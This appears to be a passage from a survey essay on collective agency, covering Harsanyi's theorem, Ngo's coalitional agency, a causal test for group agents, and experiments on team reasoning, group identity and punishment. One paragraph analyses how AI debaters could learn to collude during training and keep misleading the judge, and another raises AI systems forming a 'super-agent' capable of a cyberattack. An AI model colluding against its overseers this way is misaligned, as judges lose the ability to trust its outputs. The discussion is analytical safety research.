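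*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices.

Respecting unanimity means that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, and is indifferent whenever they all are. The indifference condition means that the group's utility can depend only on the members' utilities. Each member's expected utility for a coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between the utilities of those outcomes, and the same must be true for the group. A function that always takes midpoints to midpoints is linear, so the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The preference condition rules out negative weights.

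If the partnership between the two builders who share the proceeds of a job were one agent that gave Ana and Ben equal weight, it would choose for both to work hard. Their payoffs would then total 4, compared with 2 if one slacks and 0 if both do. But this doesn't give Ana a reason to do her part, and the theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be.

Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose instead that Ana thinks there is an 80% chance of rain on Friday and Ben thinks there is a 20% chance. They consider a bet in which Ana gains 10 units of utility and Ben loses 10 if it rains, and the reverse happens if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 6, so both want to bet. But if the partnership weights their utilities equally, the gain and the loss cancel in either weather, so it is indifferent whatever probability it assigns to rain. If arranging the bet also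 reduces each member's utility by 1, the partnership opposes the bet even though both partners still want it.

Changing the weights doesn't help, because if Ana's utility counts double, halving her stake makes the weighted gains cancel again. The partnership also can't avoid the problem by using something other than a weighted sum, because Harsanyi's theorem still applies to choices that depend on a coin toss whose odds the partners agree on. It can respect unanimity in every such case only if it adopts one partner's beliefs and goals and gives the other no weight, which makes the first partner a dictator, as in the theorem about judgements.

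Ana and Ben's agreement is plausibly no reason for the partnership to take the bet, since they like it for incompatible reasons. But the partnership will then sometimes refuse what every member wants. Another response is to let the weights change. In Andrew Critch's work on "negotiable reinforcement learning", members in effect bet their influence on their predictions, so those who predict well gain power over later decisions, and the group no longer has a fixed set of goals.

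### Coalitional agency

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, argues that weighted sums are a poor model of a group even when its members agree about the facts. Suppose Ana and Ben each want only cake for themselves, and twice as much cake is twice as good. A weighted sum of their utilities is highest when Ana gets all the cake, or when Ben does, or is the same however they divide it. They might prefer to toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser can't strictly prefer a coin toss to both of its outcomes. The loser would also have a strong reason to back out. Neither can read the other's utility function, so each could lie about their own to get more.

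In 2025, Ngo proposed coalitional agency as an alternative. He thinks of an agent as a coalition of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete, each of which may itself be a coalition. A decision procedure holds the coalition together. It is incentive-compatible, which means that each member does best by following it honestly. For example, when two people divide a cake by having one cut and the other choose, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly, and neither has to know what the other wants.

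For beliefs, he suggests a prediction market. A share in *p* pays 1 if *p* turns out true, so a member who thinks *p* has an 80% chance will buy at a price of 0.6. Members can also profit from inconsistent prices. If shares in *p* and *q* each sell for 0.9 but shares in "*p* and *q*" sell for 0.3, a member who sells one share each of *p* and *q* and buys one of "*p* and *q*" collects 1.5 and never has to pay out more than 1 on balance. Trades like this push the prices towards consistency, which the court's majority votes could not guarantee.

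To choose actions, members bid in an auction for the right to carry out a plan, and the winner receives the reward the plan produces. A rational member won't bid more than the reward she expects, so she gains nothing by exaggerating a plan's merits. No later outcome can show who was right about goals, so Ngo suggests choosing them by random ballot, in which one vote is drawn at random and decides the result. Each option's chance of winning therefore equals its share of the votes. A member who votes on her own has no reason to name anything but her favourite, because her vote only matters if it is drawn.

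The random ballot also encourages compromise. Suppose Ana and Ben each value their own favourite at 10, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 7. If each votes for their own favourite, each gets 5 on average, but if both vote for the compromise, each gets 7. Ngo thinks larger coalitions form out of smaller ones through deals like this. One drawback he notes is that members have a reason to start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

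One objection is that such coalitions are unstable. If a different procedure could give every member a better result, the members have a reason to switch. Once no such improvement remains, the coalition behaves as if it maximised some weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps with a coin toss to settle ties. Coalitional agency would then be only a step towards the kind of agent Harsanyi described. In reply to a related defence of weighted sums, Ngo argues that the merged agent would be unstable in practice. Members have reason to lie while negotiating the weights, and to break the deal once they see that they will gain nothing more from it. Outsiders can also change who gets the cake by making it slightly easier to serve one member than the other.

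The objection applies to members who can foresee every outcome and enforce any agreement, and Ngo's reply applies to members who can't. But his procedures also need some enforcement. If Ben votes for the compromise and Ana secretly votes for her favourite, she gets 8.5 on average instead of 7, and he gets 3.5, so the vote deal is a prisoner's dilemma. Cutting and choosing gives Ana and Ben no reason to lie if they follow the rules, but it doesn't stop one of them from taking the whole cake.

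Ngo calls the theory vague and tentative. His main hypothesis, which he has not proved, is that expected-utility maximisers who bargained over how to make decisions would often settle on something like these markets, auctions and votes. If so, we could treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals.

### Kulveit's requirements for a theory of hierarchical agency

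Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, introduces Jan Kulveit as the leader of a group that studies the mathematics of systems composed of humans and AIs. In *Hierarchical Agency*, an edited conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit asks for a way to describe agents composed of agents that meets three requirements.

First, the parts and the whole must be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent and can't be a member of something larger. Second, the theory must be able to describe real situations, such as a company that believes things its employees don't, wants them to be more loyal, or gains agency at their expense. Third, the objects must represent something like goals and beliefs. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" are an existing formalism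 that comes close, but Kulveit thinks they are better suited to representing actions.

Harsanyi's theorem meets the first and third requirements, since expected-utility maximisers combine into an expected-utility maximiser. But it fails the second because it can't describe a group whose members have different beliefs and still influence its decisions. Ngo's proposal is more flexible, but it meets the first requirement only if his hypothesis about prices and votes is right.

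No theory yet meets all three, and Kulveit says he has no satisfactory answer to what makes something a real composite agent. For now he relies on Dennett's test. He hopes for a theory, as simple and powerful as game theory, that could eventually be used to define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He says some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their own motives, while he tries to have desires that trust the whole. The whole also needn't be more powerful than its parts, as with a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which is a composite agent but not a strong one.

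A reader of the post objected that people who study economies, nations and minds use mathematics for parts of these systems but rarely for the whole. Kulveit replied that AI safety may need a mathematical account of the whole, because people will have to specify how an AI system's values should change over time, and a mathematical specification would hold up better as systems become more intelligent. This argument is a reason to want such an account, but it doesn't show that one is possible.

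One candidate is active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent constantly tries to reduce the gap between its predictions and its observations, either by changing its beliefs or by acting to make them true. A goal is then a prediction that the agent is slow to give up. Kulveit likes that the theory expresses everything as roughly one type of thing, beliefs, and that in some versions predictions and control pass both up and down between levels. Ngo objects that it treats an agent as cooperative internally and strategic only towards others, which gives one level a special status. Advocates of active inference have proposed frameworks for groups, but Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) judge in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that such work either gives no general criterion for when a group is an agent or applies only to particular domains.

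### A causal test for collective agents

Jørgensen and colleagues propose that a group is a collective agent if a simpler model, in which a single agent pursues a goal, correctly predicts how the group will respond to changes in its situation. This criterion is a mathematical version of Dennett's test, but it also requires the prediction to hold when someone intervenes on the system.

They start from a detailed causal model of what each variable depends on, including each member's decisions. The model also includes the members' policies, which are their rules for acting on what they observe, and how these policies depend on the rest of the system. Someone is an agent in this model if her policy is a rational response in all circumstances, given some utility function. In the main version, "rational" means that she does as well as she can given what everyone else is doing. Anything would count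 as an agent under a utility function that ranks all outcomes equally, so they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in some circumstances.

The next step is to translate the detailed model into a simpler one. A researcher can change something in the detailed model, work out the result and summarise it in the simpler model's terms. Or she can translate the change into those terms first and work out the result in the simpler model. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same answer for every change the translation covers.

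The first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward it will bring. The actor's goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, whose goal is to predict accurately. Neither has the goal of getting reward, yet the system as a whole seems to seek it.

Suppose action 1 leads to a good state 80% of the time and action 0 does so 30% of the time. The system gets a reward with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for action 1 and 0.34 for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If an engineer swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.26 and 0.66, and the actor switches to action 0. A single agent that maximised reward would make the same choice both times. Jørgensen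 and colleagues prove that the choices match for any probabilities, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction.

This solves a puzzle from earlier work. A standard method for reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence the state, although the system does influence it. The incentive appears only when the actor and critic are modelled as one agent. However, the one-agent model leaves out the critic, so it doesn't predict the effects of changing the critic. For example, if someone tampered with the critic's predictions, the actor might choose the worse action.

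Sharing a goal is not enough for collective agency. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But if each agent expects the other to choose 0, each does best by choosing 0 too, and both may keep doing so. The one-agent model then fails. It succeeds if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. It would also succeed if both used team reasoning, since the only sensible answer to "what should we do?" is that both should choose 1.

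They also prove that a group isn't a non-trivial agent when three conditions hold. None of its components ever changes its policy in response to changes elsewhere in the system, the simpler model keeps every distinction in what the components observe, and every possible change to the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The reasoning is that if no part ever adapts its policy, their combination can't either.

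The condition about observations prevents a fixed policy from appearing to change. Suppose a guard always runs from a red alarm and always ignores a blue one. If the simpler model records only "alarm", the guard will seem to become more timid whenever red alarms become more common, though the policy is the same. The result also shows that this test is stricter than Dennett's. A thermostat reacts to the temperature, but its rule stays the same if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it isn't a non-trivial agent.

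### Countries as agents in a voting simulation

Most groups will fit a one-agent model only approximately. To measure how well, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*², where *q* is the country's pollution, *Q* is the world's, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens gain from pollution at home up to a point and lose from pollution worldwide. The researchers then lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

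The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 changes to the citizens' preferences to predict how each one affects the countries' utility functions, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline was to predict that pollution stays the same after every change.

| Voting rule | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Change in error |
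|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

VCG stands for Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, after the three economists who developed it. Each member reports how much each option is worth to them, and the group takes the option with the highest total. Each member then pays the loss their report imposes on the others. Suppose Ana would gain 30 from a new street lamp and Ben 20, while their neighbour Chloe would lose 40. The total is +10, so they install the lamp. Without Ana the total would be −20, so she pays 20, and by the same reasoning Ben pays 10. Chloe's report didn't change the outcome, so she pays nothing.

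Ana can't gain by lying on her own, because what she pays depends only on what the others report. If the lamp were worth 15 to her and she reported 30, she would pay 20 for it and lose 5. But two members can cheat together. If Ana and Ben both report 100, the group would install the lamp even if either report were left out, so neither pays anything. The rule also requires members to be able to compensate one another for losses in a common currency.

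Under VCG, the sum of the citizens' utilities has exactly the form used in the simpler model, so the researchers knew in advance that the countries would be collective agents. The small error comes from the neural network. Median voting, in which the country adopts the middle citizen's choice, is a better test because no one had proved that it would produce collective agents.

Even so, the median result is weaker evidence than it seems that countries behave like agents. In the simpler model, a country pollutes *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*, where *A*, *B* and *D* are its own versions of the citizens' parameters. The network can assign each country a new value of *A*/*B* after every change, so some value always matches the country's pollution exactly, whether or not the country behaves like an agent. A low error therefore mainly shows that a network can learn how pollution depends on the citizens'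 preferences. A more convincing test would change one country's policy and check whether the others react as their supposed goals predict. The researchers did use changes in other countries to estimate how strongly each country responds to world pollution, but the errors in the table don't separately measure how well that worked.

The random dictator rule picks one citizen from each country and follows that person's preferences. The countries were unpredictable because a different citizen could rule each time. If the same citizen always ruled, the country would fit the one-agent model perfectly, because its goals would be that citizen's goals. This unpredictability is also a problem for Ngo, since his random ballot follows one randomly drawn voter. He could answer that he takes the coalition's goals to be the whole spread of votes, not the one drawn, but the simulation didn't test a model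 of that kind.

### What a behavioural test leaves out

Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim that agency consists only of goal-directed behaviour. Their test doesn't measure whether members have intentions about one another, owe each other anything, or think of themselves as "we". It can't distinguish a group held together by trust from one held together by fear if both respond to changes in the same way. Kulveit wants a theory that can express this difference, among other things. Many different goals can also fit the same behaviour. The models describe groups that have settled into a stable pattern, so they don't show how a group becomes an agent, or what happens while its members are still learning and adjusting their strategies to one another.

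These omissions matter less if the aim is to find out whether a group is dangerous. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems could unintentionally form a "super-agent" with goals and abilities that none of them has alone. The actor-critic system is a small, harmless example of a group with a goal that neither part has alone. They also mention groups of AI agents that use up a shared resource, and groups that combine harmless abilities to carry out a cyberattack. But a group can do serious harm without being a collective agent. Agents that use up a shared resource may do so because they fail to act as one agent, since a single agent that needed the resource would have a reason to conserve it.

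They suggest using their test on debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that each exposes the other's mistakes. Debate fails if the debaters collude, so a proof that they can't form a collective agent could provide some assurance. The existing result provides little assurance, because two debaters could learn to collude during training and continue to do so afterwards with fixed policies. The result applies to them even if they respond to each other's arguments, since a fixed policy can include such responses. They would therefore no longer count as a non-trivial collective agent, even though they would still be misleading the judge.

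## Laboratory experiments on how people come to think as "we"

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents with identical payoffs can get stuck on the worse of two matching choices. Game theorists call this game Hi-Lo. The players choose separately, and each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. In experiments almost everyone chooses High, but it is surprisingly hard to explain the reasoning that leads them to do so.

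### Why best-response reasoning cannot recommend High

Suppose the two builders, Ana and Ben, play Hi-Lo once, and Ana wants the best reply to whatever Ben does. If he chooses High with probability *p*, High is worth 2*p* to her and Low is worth 1 − *p*, so High is better when *p* is above one third. But Ben's choice depends on what he expects of her, so she can't estimate *p* without already knowing what she will do. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning neither player could gain by changing their choice alone. *Team Reasoning* notes a third equilibrium, in which each player picks High with probability one third. Each then expects two thirds of a unit, less than the one unit each would get if both chose Low.

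In *Theories of Team Agency*, Gold and Sugden (2007) conclude that perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational still can't deduce that they should choose High. Both players do better if they both choose High, but High is better for Ana only if Ben chooses it too, and Ben's best choice depends on Ana's in the same way.

Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, point out that it doesn't help in Hi-Lo if the players care about each other. The players' payoffs are equal in every outcome, so a mixture of 60% Ana's payoff and 40% Ben's is the same as Ana's own payoff. When they shared the proceeds of a job, by contrast, Ana had a reason to work hard once she gave enough weight to Ben's gains.

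Team reasoning avoids this regress because Ana starts from what she and Ben should do together. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the idea most fully, and Gold and Sugden set it out as an argument. Its premises are that Ana belongs to a group, all its members identify with it and want the best result for it, one combination of actions is uniquely best, and all this is common knowledge. The conclusion is that she should choose her part of that combination. Unlike a best reply, this conclusion isn't conditional on what she expects Ben to do. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, argue that choosing High can be rational given that a player identifies with the group, which leaves open whether she will identify with it.

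### Uncertainty about who identifies

The question is more pressing in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player can lose by cooperating. The payoffs below are an example, with Ana's listed first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana cooperates | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| Ana defects | 4, −2 | 2, 2 |

If the group's payoff is the average of the two players' payoffs, it is 3 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 2 when neither does. Under team reasoning, both should therefore cooperate. The game theorist Ken Binmore calls this kind of conclusion "a wrong analysis of the wrong game". He argues that if the payoffs already include everything the players care about, defecting gives Ana more of what she wants whatever Ben does, so not defecting would be irrational. Gold and Sugden agree that this holds for a player who sees herself as a separate agent, but they deny that she has to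 see herself that way.

It would also not be enough for Ana and Ben each to adopt the average as a personal goal. If Ana expects Ben to defect, cooperating would lower the average from 2 to 1, so she should defect too, and Ben can reason the same way about her. Their dilemma would become a version of Hi-Lo, and they would still have to reason as one agent to solve it.

Bacharach thought that people don't choose whether to see a game as a problem for "us". The idea comes to mind or it doesn't, much as the same drawing can look like a duck or a rabbit. He thought a player is more likely to think as "we" if she notices that both players gain by cooperating, and less likely if she notices that her partner could double-cross her. So a player who thinks as "we" can't be sure that her partner does too.

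Suppose each player identifies with the pair with probability *w*, independently of the other, and anyone who doesn't identify defects. If those who identify all cooperate, then both players cooperate with probability *w*², exactly one does with probability 2*w*(1 − *w*), and neither does with probability (1 − *w*)². The group can expect

3*w*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*) + 2(1 − *w*)² = 3*w*² − 2*w* + 2.

If those who identify defect instead, the group gets 2 for certain. Cooperation is better only if *w* is greater than two thirds. It is worth 1.75 at *w* = 0.5 and 2.32 at *w* = 0.8.

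In this calculation, Gold and Sugden evaluate the rule before anyone knows who identifies. Once Ana knows that she does, she could reason that the rule gives the group 3 if Ben identifies and 1 if he doesn't. The average is 1 + 2*w*, which is more than 2 when *w* is greater than one half, a less strict threshold than Gold and Sugden's.

Some games have no threshold. When Ana and Ben shared the proceeds of a job, each person's effort helped the pair whatever the other did, so under Bacharach's theory, Ana should work hard even if she is almost certain that Ben will slack.

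In Sugden's version, by contrast, a team reasoner acts on the group's goal only if she has reason to believe that the others identify with the group and will reason the same way. Gold and Sugden compare this to a treaty that comes into force only when enough countries have ratified it. A country that ratifies early is committed, but doesn't have to act until then. Assurance about the others could come from a promise or from experience. If people in a town usually give directions to strangers who ask, each resident has some evidence that the others accept the practice. Sugden claims that many people reason like this, not that everyone ought to.

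### Tests of team reasoning

According to Gold and Sugden, typically 40 to 50% of players cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas that they play once, anonymously and for money. Bacharach's theory fits these figures well, because it says that some players will see the game as a problem for "us" and others as a problem for "me". But a theory that about half of people are altruistic would also fit them well.

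The high rate of success in Hi-Lo is also weak evidence for team reasoning, because a rival theory, level-k reasoning, predicts it too. In its usual form, a level-0 player picks at random, and a player at each higher level makes the best reply to a player one level below. Against a partner who picks at random, High is worth 1 on average and Low is worth a half. A level-1 player therefore chooses High, and so do players at every higher level, without any of them thinking as "we". To test team reasoning, experimenters need games in which the two theories predict different choices.

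Colman and colleagues ran two experiments with the same 81 people, most of them undergraduates, and paid them according to their choices in randomly selected games. In the first, each person chose among five ways of assigning money to themselves and an anonymous partner, with the choices presented as short stories. In a story about collecting for charity, the option that was best for the pair gave £5 to the chooser and £6 to the partner, while the selfish option gave £6 and £4. Fifty-nine per cent chose the option that was best for the pair, and 35% chose the selfish one. In a story about a prize draw, the selfish option gave £6 and £2, so giving up £1 would have gained the partner £4 rather than £2. Yet only 23% chose the option that was best for the pair, and 54% chose the selfish one.

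The story therefore made a large difference, as Bacharach's theory of framing would suggest. But the charity story was about a best friend and the prize draw was about a neighbour, so closeness may have mattered as well as the purpose of the money. Sugden raised a more basic problem in a comment, *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*. Each choice added fixed sums to the two players' totals, whatever the partner did. A generous player could therefore choose the best option for the pair without thinking of "us", so the experiment couldn't separate team reasoning from generosity.

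The second experiment used five abstract games with three options each. The players did best together if both chose C, but the only Nash equilibrium was for both to choose E. The last column below shows what a level-1 player would choose, which is the best reply to a partner who picks at random.

| Game | Chose C | Chose D | Chose E | Level-1 choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% | D |
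| 2 | 56.8% | 3.7% | 39.5% | E |
| 3 | 55.6% | 39.5% | 4.9% | C or D |
| 4 | 86.4% | 6.2% | 7.4% | C |
| 5 | 54.3% | 0.0% | 45.7% | E |

Colman and colleagues compared C with E and found large differences in games 1, 3 and 4. Comparing C with the level-1 choice gives weaker support for team reasoning. The most impressive result, in game 4, is not evidence for team reasoning over level-1 reasoning, because both theories predict it. In games 1, 2 and 5, which are more informative, a little over half the players chose C and most of the others made the level-1 choice. This supports Sugden's suggestion that some players were team reasoners and others were not. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, add that players may have made so many level-0 and level-1 choices because the games were too hard to think about.

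In each game, 76 to 88% of the players who chose C expected their partner to choose it too. Sugden's version requires some confidence of this kind. But players may also just assume that others will choose as they do, and cooperate because they expect their partner to cooperate if they do. In their reply to critics, *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) accept that this could explain their results, but object that it fails in simple games where the best outcome requires the two players to do different things. If one person has to hold a ladder while the other climbs, it doesn't help for each to expect the other to do the same as them.

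A better test uses several copies of the best prize. Suppose two players choose among five options and get paid only if they pick the same one. Four indistinguishable options pay 10 each, and the fifth pays 9. If both players pick a ten, they will match a quarter of the time and can expect 2.5, but if both pick the nine, they are sure of 9. A team reasoner therefore picks the nine. A level-1 player, who thinks her partner picks at random, has a one in five chance of matching whatever she picks, so she picks a ten. Players at higher levels do the same.

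Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, reported one experiment that strongly supported team reasoning and another that supported a version of level-k reasoning. According to Faillo and colleagues, in the games with repeated prizes, large majorities in Amsterdam picked the option that was best for the pair, but players in Nottingham picked all the options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. The experimenters suspected that the other games in the session explained the difference. In Amsterdam, these included sets of labels with an obvious odd one out, which may have prompted players to look for the odd prize.

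Later experiments have not consistently favored one explanation. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed games in which the best reply to a random partner differs from the best joint choice, and their results were inconsistent with players choosing the best reply. Faillo and colleagues used games with three matching outcomes, two of which were interchangeable. Players were more likely to find the best joint choice when it divided the money more equally than the alternatives, and less likely when each alternative, taken alone, would have paid both players more, as with the nine among the tens. Faillo and colleagues also reviewed earlier work, in which even a slight conflict of interest made it harder for players to coordinate on an option with a conspicuous label. They conclude that people use both kinds of reasoning and that the game affects which one they use. This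 seems right, but it means that team reasoning predicts much less than it would if people always used it.

### How little it takes to create a group

The experiments above mostly rely on the game to make players identify with a group. Social psychologists have tried to create that identification directly. *Social Categorization and Intergroup Behaviour* (Henri Tajfel and colleagues, 1971) reported experiments on 14- and 15-year-old schoolboys from Bristol. In one, the boys looked at slides of paintings, and the experimenters then told them that they preferred either Klee or Kandinsky, but had assigned them to these groups at random. Each boy then sat alone and divided money between pairs of other boys, whom he knew only by code number and group.

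The boys favoured their own group, although its members had no history, no contact and no common task. They were also willing to let their group earn less so that it would beat the other group. One list of options ran from 7 points for a boy in one's own group and 1 for a boy in the other, up to 19 and 25. A boy who only wanted his group to earn as much as possible would choose 19 and 25, but many choices were shifted towards 7 and 1. Fairness also influenced the choices, many of which were compromises.

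Tajfel and John Turner explained this with social identity theory. People base part of their self-image on the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Turner later developed self-categorisation theory to explain in more detail when this happens. A person can think of herself as an individual or as a typical member of some category, and a category becomes salient when it comes to mind easily and the differences between groups seem large compared with the differences within them. Other members' interests then seem to be hers as well. This is close to Bacharach's "we" frame, but the boys' choices show a difference. A boy can want his group to beat another and pursue that goal by himself, without working out what his group should do together.

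In *Not Me or Thee but We* (1988), Robyn Dawes, Alphons van de Kragt and John Orbell divided fourteen strangers at random into two groups of seven. Each person could keep $6 or give it away, in which case the experimenters doubled it and shared it among other people. Givers got nothing back from their own gifts, so keeping the money always earned them more. In some sessions the money went to the giver's own group, and in others it went to the other group. Only some groups could talk beforehand.

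When the money stayed in the group, roughly four in five people gave it away after a discussion, compared with fewer than two in five without one. When it went to the other group, only about three in ten gave it away, even after a discussion. The difference suggests that ten minutes of talk made people loyal to the others in the room, rather than simply reminding them to be generous. But people also make promises in a discussion, and in a companion paper the same researchers found that promising went with more cooperation only in groups where everyone had promised. That looks more like Sugden's assurance, or Gilbert's joint commitment, than a feeling of belonging alone.

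### Identity or expected reciprocity

The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi thought that people favour their own group because they expect something in return. On his view, if Ana helps another member of her group, she expects help from someone in it, though not necessarily from the person she helped, and she wants to keep a good reputation there. In Tajfel's experiments, the boys gave no money to themselves, but each knew that others were dividing money that might come to him. In *Raising the Minimum in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (1993), David Karp, Yamagishi and colleagues removed this reason to expect a return by paying some participants a fixed sum that didn't depend on anyone else's choices. Those participants didn't favour their own group.

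Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune tested the idea in another way in 2008, using a dictator game, in which one person divides money and the other has to accept the split. If identity drives favouritism, givers should favour their own group whenever they know the recipient belongs to it. If givers are looking after their reputations, it should also matter whether the recipient knows. Givers favoured their own group only when both people knew that they shared a group.

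In *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu meta-analysed 212 effect sizes from this literature. They measured favouritism by *d*, the difference between average cooperation with insiders and with outsiders, in standard deviations.

| | *d* |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.32 |
| No mutual dependence, such as dictator games | 0.19 |
| Mutual dependence, such as prisoner's dilemmas | 0.42 |

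An effect of 0.32 is modest. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision involving an insider would be more generous than one involving an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if groups made no difference. The effect was stronger when both sides knew they belonged to the same group, and it came from extra cooperation with insiders rather than hostility to outsiders.

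The larger effect under mutual dependence supports Yamagishi. The smaller effect in dictator games is harder for him to explain, unless people protect their reputation out of habit even when it can't help them. So identity on its own probably has some effect, but a weaker one than Tajfel's experiments suggested. This comparison is less decisive than Karp and Yamagishi's experiment because the studies also differed in other ways.

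The importance of shared knowledge doesn't show whether Yamagishi or the theorists of team reasoning are right, though. On Sugden's version of team reasoning, Ana would also hold back if Ben didn't know that they belong to the same group, because she would have no reason to expect him to ask what "we" should do. The explanations differ in whether Ana expects a benefit for herself, as Yamagishi holds, or expects Ben to do his part, as Sugden holds. This difference matters for groups with AI members, since a program may reliably do its part without being able to return a favour or damage anyone's reputation.

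More recent large studies confirm that people favour insiders but complicate the explanation. Angelo Romano, Yamagishi, Balliet and colleagues had 18,411 people in 42 countries play prisoner's dilemmas with partners of their own nationality, of other nationalities or of no stated nationality. *National Parochialism Is Ubiquitous Across 42 Nations Around the World* (2021) reports that people cooperated more with compatriots, to a similar degree across the countries. They did so whether their decisions were public or private, so concern for reputation can't fully explain the result. Players may still have cooperated more with compatriots because they expected more cooperation in return. People also have a lifetime of experience with nationality, so this result doesn't show that a preference for Klee would have the same effect.

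### Does identification lead to team reasoning?

If team reasoning depends on identification, people who feel more like a "we" should be better at finding choices like the nine among the tens. *Testing team reasoning* (Thom, Afzal and Gold, 2023) tested this online with 632 British and American students. To create identification in half of them, the experimenters combined techniques from earlier research. Students in this half counted words such as "we" and "our" in a passage, while the rest counted words such as "they". The experimenters also matched each student in the identification half with someone of the same nationality and political preference, called that person "your partner", and rolled one die for the pair to decide whether to triple both players' winnings. Everyone then played coordination games with cards that they could tell apart only by the prizes. Afterwards, they rated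 how close they felt to the other player by choosing among pairs of overlapping circles.

The attempt to create identification did not have the expected effect. People who happened to feel closer to their partners made more of the choices that team reasoning predicts, but the correlation was only 0.18, so closeness accounted for about 3% of the variation. The direction of causation is also unclear, since a player who approached the game as a joint problem may have felt closer to her partner as a result.

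In a second experiment, Thom and colleagues asked people to bring a friend to the laboratory, then had them play with either the friend or a stranger. Closeness was again associated with team reasoning among strangers, but not among friends. When the researchers grouped players by their pattern of choices, 46.4% of those playing with strangers fitted team reasoning, compared with 20.6% of those playing with friends. They did this analysis after seeing the other results, so it needs repeating. They attribute the difference to friends knowing each other well enough to try to predict what the other will pick. Strangers lack that knowledge, so they may do better to ask what both players should do.

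## How lasting human groups keep up cooperation

Most of the experiments described so far ended after people had made a few choices, but members of a village or a firm can watch one another for years, punish those who cheat and refuse to deal with them again. Economists study these behaviors with the public goods game, a social dilemma in which several players usually play several rounds.

### The public goods game and costly punishment

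In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play a public goods game. In each round, four players get 20 tokens each and decide at the same time how many to contribute to a project. Each contributed token pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the contributor. Each player therefore earns 0.4 × 80 = 32 tokens if all four contribute everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. If only one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each. A player loses 0.6 tokens on each token contributed, so a selfish player contributes nothing.

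People usually start out more generous than that. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 experiments without punishment. In the early rounds, players contributed an average of 40 to 60% of what they had. In the last round, 73% of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

In Zurich, each group also played ten rounds in which players saw what each of the others had contributed and could then punish them. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points cost more. Some players stayed with the same three partners throughout, and others got a new group every round. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

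| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

The effect appeared whether the rounds with punishment came first or second. Players who could not punish saw only the group's total contribution, which might have explained part of the difference, but Fehr and Gächter (1999) report in an earlier version of the paper that showing them individual contributions changed nothing.

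If the three contributors each give the lone free rider two points, his 44 tokens fall by 60% to 17.6, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. Each punisher pays 2 tokens and ends up with 22. But if one of them holds back, that player saves 2 tokens and the free rider still falls to 26.4. Punishing is therefore a social dilemma too, and a selfish player would leave it to the others. The students punished anyway, even when they were very unlikely to meet the same person again. The 1999 version attributes this to anger, which was stronger the further a free rider's contribution fell below the others'.

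Punishment also reduces earnings. In Zurich, groups that could punish earned less at first than groups that could not. By the last round, they earned about 20% more if their members had stayed together and about 10% more if they had not. They earned more because contributions were higher and players, especially in the stable groups, had less reason to punish.

### When punishment fails

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a similar game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and each token spent on punishment reduced the target's earnings by three. In Boston, average contributions were 9.3 tokens without punishment and 18.0 with it. In Muscat they were 10.0 and 9.9, and in Athens 6.4 and 5.7.

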